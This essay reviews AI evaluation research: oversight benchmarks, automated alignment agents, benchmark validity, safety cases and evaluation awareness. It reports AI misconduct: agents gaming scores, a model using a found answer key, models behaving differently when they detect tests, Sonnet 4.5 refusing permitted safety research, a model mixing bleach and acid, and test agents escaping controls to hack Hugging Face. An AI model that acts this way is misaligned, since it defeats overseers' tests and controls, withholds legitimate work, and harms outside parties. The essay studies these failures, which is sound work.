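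In all four games, the Houdinis deceived because a prompt told them to. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) discuss this weakness in their test in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They score an oversight method by how much better an AI does when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the score is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. In a small trial with 100 questions, debate did best.

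Getting both numbers requires telling a model which answer to defend. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark "only works because existing language models follow instructions" to be truthful or untruthful. A model that deceives for its own reasons might wait for a good opportunity to lie, or lie only where the judge is weakest, and a model instructed to lie may do neither.

Dropping the instruction would create a different problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a method in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge using this method would be very accurate. Researchers who measured only accuracy could conclude that this method was the best form of oversight, even though it provides none.

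### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The largest recent test of this approach uses current models both as the systems with alignment failures and as the researchers trying to fix them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had introduced a simpler agent for fixing such failures.

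For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, wrote it up and submitted it. If a monitor approved the code, the training ran for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents saw the scores, shared their findings and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, since that would have tested the stronger model's alignment rather than their research.

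The score resembles the performance gap recovered, except that its ceiling is a perfect result. A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70% has closed half of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the gaps closed, which prevented them from neglecting any benchmark. If they closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

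Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap. The improvements also appeared on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and on one benchmark per failure that the agents had never seen. In most tests with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals. These results are much better evidence that the improvements carry over than scores on the training benchmarks would be, though even the largest step was between two small models.

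Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People submitted each idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would score about 8 points above the average and the best of four about 3. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score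 and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat.

The size of the agents' lead depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. The experiment shows that repeated trial and error can beat a person's first idea, but it can't show whether the agents would beat people who had the same chance to experiment.

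Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference in the August study, but in the April study, giving each agent a different broad direction made the group faster and more successful. The two studies used different tasks and models, and the August agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them much of what a human suggestion could add.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the detected cheating produced a reported method. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, and its count excludes any cheating it missed. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating and that a future agent might try harder.

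They also tested a setup closer to the future they have in mind, in which a model aligns its stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early Opus was barely stronger than Sonnet, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on a general capability index, so the trial provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger model. Sonnet also optimised for Petri, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems that those ten scores don't measure.

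### What about failures nobody has chosen?

Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures that already had benchmarks and published methods for reducing them, and the agents relied heavily on that work. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published research. In a single trial without the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap, down from 29%. Agents working on an unknown failure would have no literature to survey and no benchmark score to improve.

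The unseen benchmarks show that a repair for deception works on new examples of deception, which is valuable, but somebody still had to know that deception was the problem. Even this generalization required varied benchmarks, since training against a single one did not produce a general repair. Mitigating one failure can also aggravate another, so in the Opus trial Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. They could not have applied that rule to failures they weren't measuring.

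The study's blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and that narrower claim fits the evidence.

Some researchers hope that AIs will learn good habits on work that people can grade and keep them on work that people can't. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, an essay from early 2025, proposes to test this by withholding several years of alignment research from an AI and seeing how much of it the AI rediscovers. It assumes that the AI is already honestly trying to help. Commenters objected that the dangerous errors are the ones that look like good work, and that an AI might be able to tell when nobody could check it. The August study doesn't settle this dispute, because its agents always had a score to aim for. How well such agents do on open-ended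 research is a separate measurement question.

A cheap next experiment would be to hide one of the ten failures from the agents. They would train a model to fix the other nine, and researchers would then measure whether the hidden failure had improved, stayed the same or got worse. Repeating this for each failure would give ten small tests of how repairs affect a problem that the agents weren't looking for. A good result would be only modest reassurance, because the hidden failure would still be one that people know how to measure, but a bad result would be a clear warning.

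Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new failures. It would learn to predict the flaws of each earlier generation of AI from what developers knew about the one before. Researchers could test it on generations whose flaws are now known, which would give it a track record that few methods in this field have. But it could learn only from failures that people eventually noticed, and those may differ from the ones that stay hidden.

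## When does a test score predict real ability?

Most proxy tasks for AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The success of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers matters only to the extent that their benchmark scores predict the behaviour people care about.

### Kinds of validity

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model could find unknown security flaws in the software that runs its data centre. Testing the model on the real software would be risky, so the staff write 100 short programs with one planted flaw in each, and the model finds 80 of the flaws.

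The test has construct validity if the score of 80 reflects skill at finding flaws. It could instead reflect that planted flaws can look out of place or, if the staff adapted public programs, that the model may remember the originals from its training. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several checks drawn from psychologists' work on things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The programs should contain every important kind of flaw (content validity). Models that do well should also do well on other tests of flaw-finding (convergent validity). The scores should not simply reflect something else, such as how well a model obeys formatting rules (discriminant validity).

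External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. A model that finds a flaw in 50 lines of code may miss one that involves six files in a million-line program. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict later performance. If a laboratory tests ten models and the ones with higher scores go on to find more real flaws, the test predicts well.

Bean and colleagues treat all of these checks as aspects of construct validity, but it helps to keep them separate because a test can pass one and fail another. Newer models are usually better at almost everything, so across ten models of different ages, even a spelling test might predict which ones find the most flaws. The test would stop predicting this as soon as a developer trained a model specifically to spell.

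### What benchmark papers leave out

To see how benchmark designers handle these problems, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading AI conferences up to 2024. Keyword searches and screening by a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected and reviewed the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one. The table below is based on their percentages.

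| Weakness | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| No complete real-world tasks | over 90% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 84% |
| No comparison with human performance | 68% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 47% |
| At least some questions chosen because they were easy to obtain | 39% |
| A definition of the ability that other researchers might dispute | 37% |
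| No definition of the ability | 22% |

Easily obtained questions can be misleading because they were written for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't show how well it would handle large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

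Omitting statistics such as standard errors matters most when people rank models. If one model finds 80 of 100 planted flaws and another finds 75, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the five-point lead could easily be luck.

These percentages describe what papers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its designers never defended it. They are also approximate. When two reviewers separately coded the same 46 papers, their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, so it misses many newer tests of AI agents.

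### Separating ability from size

One of the researchers behind the review has tried to formalize construct validity mathematically. The difficulty is similar to one that would arise if children aged 6 to 16 took tests in reading, arithmetic and drawing. Their scores would be correlated, mainly because older children do better at everything. A statistician who didn't know their ages might find a strong common factor and call it general ability.

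A language model's size affects its test scores much as a person's age affects theirs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines two existing methods for estimating abilities from many benchmark scores. The method from psychology treats scores as signs of hidden abilities but doesn't account for model size, so the main "ability" it extracts is little more than size. The method from computer science compresses a model's scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict its results on other tasks. It doesn't account for errors in the scores, so it overfits to the peculiarities of particular benchmarks.

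Kearns combined the psychological and computer-science methods in a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences its abilities, its abilities influence its scores, and every score contains some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the structured model fitted the data better than the psychological method did, after accounting for complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer-science method did.

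With enough scores from other models, the laboratory in the example could use such an analysis to judge whether its test measures anything beyond model size. But the analysis explains benchmark scores using other benchmark scores, so it cannot reveal a fault that all the benchmarks share, such as an automatic grader that accepts poor work. Somebody has to compare the test with the real task to find that kind of fault.

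### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. It scores an AI's fix by running automated tests on the code. The projects' maintainers look for more than passing tests before they merge a fix into the official code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models for 95 of the 500 problems, without knowing who or what had written them. The automated tests had passed 265 of these fixes. METR included the 31 that failed to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

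The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower than their automated test scores with the adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

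The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 fixes. A 95% confidence interval for the human acceptance rate runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its error bars, but it is too small to account for the whole gap.

Some rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and METR thinks better prompting could correct many of those faults. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a fix after a maintainer's comments. Other conditions favoured the models, such as the instruction to maintainers not to object if a fix lacked its own tests. The automated tests wrongly rejected a fix for only one of the 27 problems that METR checked.

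The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rates, but this result is weak. When METR included only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

A gap like this would also shorten time horizons, which METR mostly measures with automatically scored tasks. On the curve fitted earlier to METR's game, the imagined AI passes half of its 200-hour tasks. If people would accept only 70% of the work that passes, the AI has to pass 71% of the time to produce acceptable work half of the time, which it does only on tasks of up to about 69 hours. If people would accept only half of the work that passes, the AI would have to pass every time, so it has no 50% horizon. These figures are only illustrative,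 because the human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, and nobody knows whether the acceptance rate would be the same for a month's work.

### Research without a score

Anyone who hopes to hand safety research to AI needs to know how well AI does work that no program can score. Some developers have tried to find out by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance depends partly on luck. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Developers can also submit several papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

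Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced the "shadow evaluation" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question of a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public, then had the submission's authors review the agent's paper as if for a conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. They did this for two submissions, each time giving Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments and full access to the web.

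The agents did all the engineering without help, but neither made substantial progress on its question. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like those of the original authors, then discarded them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept. The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

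Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan also acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators with different views, who disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions. Still, a mild bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, and a second trial on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had similar results.

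The unspent money is harder to interpret. Both agents finished with more than half of their main budget and hours of time left, although they had instructions to use what remained. A human supervisor could have sent them back to work, so the result may understate what a researcher and an agent could do together. It seems a fair measure of agents working alone, which is what forecasts of fully automated research assume.

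Chen and colleagues' agents, which ran on the same model, beat human ideas within hours when they had a score to improve. A safety team planning for such agents should therefore expect people to keep choosing questions and recognising dead ends for some time after programming is automated. Kirgis and colleagues plan more trials with newer models, and the results could quickly overturn that advice.

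### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on some written tests of biology, so people worry that a beginner could use one to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give beginners this kind of help in a real laboratory, using a harmless virus. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Everyone received goals but no instructions for reaching them.

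The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results don't show much, because a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have more than doubled people's chances or somewhat reduced them, but a fivefold gain is very unlikely. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it calls for some caution. People with AI also tended to get further before failing and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps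 the researchers tracked.

Far fewer people completed the sequence than experts and superforecasters had predicted (27% of those with AI and 12% of the others). Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, writes in METR's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. He also values it as a baseline for what beginners can do, because people had disagreed about this and a baseline will make later trials easier to interpret.

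That baseline will stay relevant longer than the finding about AI, because the models dated from mid-2025. Participants mostly used models from the generation of OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

The paper offers two explanations for the gap between written tests and laboratory work. The first is that the tests measure the wrong thing for this purpose. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. For example, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The second is that participants used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of those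 with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But people who used AI more heavily were no more successful at growing cells, which is some evidence that the problem wasn't simply too little use.

### When a model fails the test

Developers also use low scores as evidence of safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company reasons that a scheming model would need situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own position, and enough stealth to match the most skilled people and evade human oversight. It cites the model's poor results on proxy tasks as evidence that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

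The laboratory in the running example could argue the same way. If a model found only 3 of the 100 planted flaws, the staff might conclude that it could not break into the data centre. This follows only if breaking in requires skill at finding flaws, a model with that skill is likely to pass the test, and the model did its best with the same tools it would have in real use.

The table shows how much the conclusion from a test result depends on the chance that a skilled model would pass. It assumes that the staff initially gave the model a 20% chance of having the skill, and that 95% of models without the skill fail the test.

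| Chance that a model with the skill fails the test | Chance that a model that failed has the skill |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 19% |

If the test is harder than a real break-in, as in the bottom row, failing it is almost no evidence of safety. More tests may not help. Suppose the model fails five tests, each of which a skilled model would fail half the time. The chance that it has the skill falls to 1% if the failures are independent, but stays at about 12% if they all have the same cause, such as a missing tool.

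Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's argument. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. The stealth tests were not fully independent, so they gave less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. The tests also examined only the language model, while a deployed system might have tools, memory and information from its users that make up for the model's weaknesses. DeepMind also had not shown that the model was trying to do well on the tests.

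The review gives no probabilities, and the two members who weighed the evidence found the process useful but not its outputs, so "weak" is an informed judgement. The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a decision to deploy a system, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or published it as research. They praised the document as unusually explicit and had little contact with the company.

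They also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both cases show how much damage one unnoticed change can do, and a misaligned model with the right access might need to escape notice only once. But both were accidents, so they don't refute a claim about deliberate scheming.

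### Testing the proxy on safe tasks first

Experiments can partly establish how often a skilled model or person would pass a proxy task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for studies of harmful uplift, where running the real task would be unethical. Researchers first describe each task by features such as its complexity, the knowledge it requires and whether its effects are reversible. They use these features to calculate how similar any two tasks are, then check whether results on the proxy predict results on other tasks within a chosen range of similarity. Only a proxy that passes this check may stand in for a dangerous task that is less similar to it.

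As an example of a passing mark, they suggest an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, where

R² = 1 − (squared errors when predicting from the proxy) / (squared errors when always guessing the average)

Both errors are totals. "Out-of-sample" means that researchers calculate them on cases they did not use to work out the prediction rule. A perfect proxy scores 1, and a proxy scores 0 if it does no better than guessing the average.

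An R² threshold of 0.25 is low for a decision about dangerous abilities. Suppose a laboratory wants to predict how many real flaws a model will find, and guessing the average is typically wrong by 10 flaws. A proxy that just passes would reduce this error to 8.7, because √(1 − 0.25) is about 0.87. The paper's appendix recommends an even lower minimum, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and an error of 9.7.

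The main weakness is the final inference from safe tasks to the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues say that findings about harmless tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones, which require people to hide what they are doing and exploit other systems' weaknesses. Their detailed protocol avoids this problem by also measuring uplift on the dangerous task, so it can't be used where it is most needed.

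The paper's method for judging a proxy's similarity to the real task is untested. In a worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid, but this figure depends on values assumed for illustration. With the same values, a proxy with no similarity would still have a 68% chance. Real values would have to come from many pairs of tasks, and little data is available. Of the nine public evaluations of harmful uplift listed in the paper, four don't give a sample size and only one has publicly released data.

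A proxy could also pass validation for the wrong reason. If the models tested range from very small to very large, almost any test will predict almost any other, just as the spelling test predicted flaw-finding. The laboratory could guard against this by comparing models of similar size and age, or by requiring the proxy to predict better than a general benchmark. If a general benchmark alone gives an R² of 0.60 and adding the proxy raises it to 0.62, the proxy adds very little predictive power.

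Even a proxy that predicts well on average can miss a sudden jump in ability. A model might find few flaws until it learns to combine several small ones into an attack, and a rule based on earlier models would not predict that.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate an AI's ability depends on how people intend to use the score. Overestimating is worse if METR plans to rely on 200-hour AIs for its research, but underestimating is worse if a company uses a test to argue that a model can't break into a data centre.

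Scores come out too high when the model has seen the answers, when a grader accepts poor work, or when the tasks are tidier than real ones. They come out too low when testers write poor prompts, withhold useful tools, allow little time or use a grader that rejects correct answers. A model that recognises a test could also fail on purpose. METR's *Notes* for November 2026 describe recent models as increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

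A test that allows only a few attempts can greatly underestimate a model's ability. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a data centre on each attempt. A single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 92%. The attacker would also know which attempt had worked. Extra attempts help less in open-ended research, where an expert might have to read all 50 of a model's papers to find the good one.

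The same study can overstate models' ability in one way and understate it in another. SWE-bench's automated tests made the models look more useful than they were, while allowing only one attempt probably hid what they could have achieved after a maintainer's comments. Halving every benchmark score could therefore correct the first error but make the second worse.

Testers can check whether a score overestimates ability by having people judge a random sample of the passing work by the standards of real use, as METR's maintainers did. They can check whether it underestimates ability by raising the number of attempts from 1 to 10 to 100 and seeing whether the score levels off. If the score is still rising at 100 attempts, it is only a lower limit on ability.

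Evaluators can give the test to people known to have the skill, with the same tools and time as the model. If experienced security engineers fail it half the time, a skilled model might too. The chance that a model has the skill despite failing would then be 12% instead of 1%.

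## Do models behave in tests as they do in real use?

Astra's clean record in OpenAI's decoy test may mean that it is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, or that it is better at recognising a decoy. The score is the same in both cases, but a company would plan differently if it knew which explanation was right.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. This can distort the results. A model may behave well because it expects someone to check, behave badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences, or exploit the test. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised questions from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found and used the answer key, as Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Evaluation Differential*.

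### How recognition hides bad behaviour

Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine a model that schemes in 5% of tests and a developer who claims that the rate in real use is at most 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25% and the claim is false.

A simple calculation illustrates how such a gap could arise. If a model recognises a share r of its tests and never misbehaves in those, then

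measured rate = (1 − r) × (rate in the tests it does not recognise)

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate in unrecognised tests, if the measured rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 95% | 100% |

The right-hand column is also the failure rate in real use if the model behaves there as it does in tests it doesn't recognise. Running more of the same tests would make the 5% more precise but wouldn't help estimate r. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a perfect record. If a model passes 100 tests without recognising any, its true failure rate is probably below 3% (the 95% upper limit). If it recognised 80 of them, only the other 20 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to about 14%.

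### Measuring awareness

The easiest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read what it writes. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of its tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the share in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone relying on unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining.

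Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models studied (models anyone can download) distinguish tests from real use internally. This internal distinction does not necessarily affect how a model behaves.

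Another method is to show a model transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Each model's overall result was an AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, with Opus 4.6 the highest, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones.

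These figures depend on details that earlier studies had overlooked. Questions that worked well for one model could leave another model scoring near chance. Which model wrote a real-use transcript also explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use. A study that compares one company's test transcripts with another company's real ones therefore partly measures writing style. The method also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about being tested while working.

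### Changing what the model believes

To find out whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in 2025, after training models not to scheme. The training had reduced covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule, but had also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement might have come from the models recognising tests. The researchers therefore edited the models' written reasoning. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed reasoning about the situation, and less common when they added reasoning about a test.

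This is causal evidence because the researchers decided which runs contained the belief. It shows the direction of the effect but not how much of the improvement came from awareness. A model may also react to edited reasoning differently than to its own.

*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a simpler intervention in an experiment on whether models' own values bias their answers. A note at the start of each prompt told the model that its behaviour was being evaluated, and the measured bias fell for almost all models. The note may have worked partly as a hint to be careful, and a model that privately guessed it was being tested would not have received that hint.

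Other results point the other way. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added and removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that whether a model recognises a test and whether it acts on that recognition vary independently.

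These findings are compatible. Deleting a sentence about a test does not necessarily remove the recognition behind it, so a model's belief that it is being tested could affect its behaviour more than the sentence does. Being observed may also affect covert rule-breaking more than ordinary answers. The evidence so far doesn't support applying a standard correction to every score. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

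### Rebuilding real work inside a test

A model may suspect a test because the setting looks artificial or because the task is unusual. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate these causes. The team took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had a language model summarise each one as a task. The models under test then did these tasks in an imitation of Claude Code, where another model played the user and invented the results of commands. The team also used the imitation for made-up tasks that gave models an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research.

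| Transcripts that models compared with real use | Task | Setting | Could models pick out the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt staff tasks | Real | Imitation | Barely: the best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance |
| Sabotage tasks | Invented | Imitation | Yes, more often than not |

The setting was therefore fairly convincing, and most of the remaining suspicion came from the tasks. The models' reasoning often included remarks that the sabotage scenarios were unusually sensitive.

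Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion of this kind does not always spoil a test. If a company gave a model the same sensitive task for real, the model would probably suspect a test then too, and behave the same way. This argument holds as long as the real task looks like the invented one, but it would fail if the real task came with months of notes and messages that no test had reproduced.

Writing style may also have affected the 62% figure. All the real-use transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged test transcripts it had produced itself. The best judge was an early version of Opus 4.5, and Li and colleagues later found that transcripts by Opus 4.5 looked most like real use to every model. The imitation could therefore be somewhat easier to detect than the figure suggests. Newer models may detect it even more easily, as Souly and colleagues expect.

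The team found no sabotage by any of the four models, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 also refused during the researchers' own work, once when asked to format text for this study and once when asked to help alter transcripts so that models would think they were in real use. These two cases show that the refusals were not just a product of the simulation, but they are too few to confirm a rate.

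### Why a correlation is not enough

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks for a robot in a laboratory or kitchen. Each instruction sounds harmless, but something in the scene makes it dangerous. For example, someone asks the robot to light a candle just below a curtain. Alt presented every task in six settings, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm.

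Models acted unsafely in 14% of episodes in chat and 47% in the simulator. Three open-weight models accounted for the increase, and the other three showed no measurable change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%. When asked to light a candle, it refused in all ten chat episodes but lit it in all ten simulator episodes. In 73% of the unsafe episodes across all models and settings, the model pointed out the hazard before acting. A developer who tested DeepSeek only in chat would have greatly underestimated how often it acts unsafely as a robot controller.

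DeepSeek also often wrote that it suspected a test. It behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it wrote this and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it safer, but suspicion was also more common in some settings than in others, which could explain the difference.

| Setting (110 episodes each) | DeepSeek suspected a test | DeepSeek acted unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imaginary robot | 61% | 2% |
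| Chat, with the model as the robot | 43% | 1% |
| Image of the scene | 33% | 21% |
| Written plan of robot commands | 57% | 49% |
| Step-by-step control through text | 9% | 48% |
| Step-by-step control in the simulator | 29% | 80% |

Almost half of the suspicious episodes were chats, where DeepSeek hardly ever acted unsafely. If suspicion made no difference within a setting, the mix of settings alone would give an unsafe rate of about 28% for suspicious episodes and 37% for the rest. That difference is nearly two-thirds of the observed gap.

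The remaining five or six points could have other causes too. An obvious hazard might make a model both suspect a test and refuse, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice the hazard and to mention a test. The other two open-weight models were also safer when they suspected a test (25% against 38% for Kimi K3, and 57% against 63% for Qwen3.8-27B), but the same objections apply.

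Alt concluded that awareness of being tested did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek suspected it was in a simulated test, reasoned that the test "probably wants the pour done", and mixed bleach with acid. Estimating the causal effect would require an experiment that randomly varies whether the model sees evidence of a test while keeping the scene and setting the same.

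### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal hacking tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

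Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents also reached systems belonging to outside parties other than Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI's technical report says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident.

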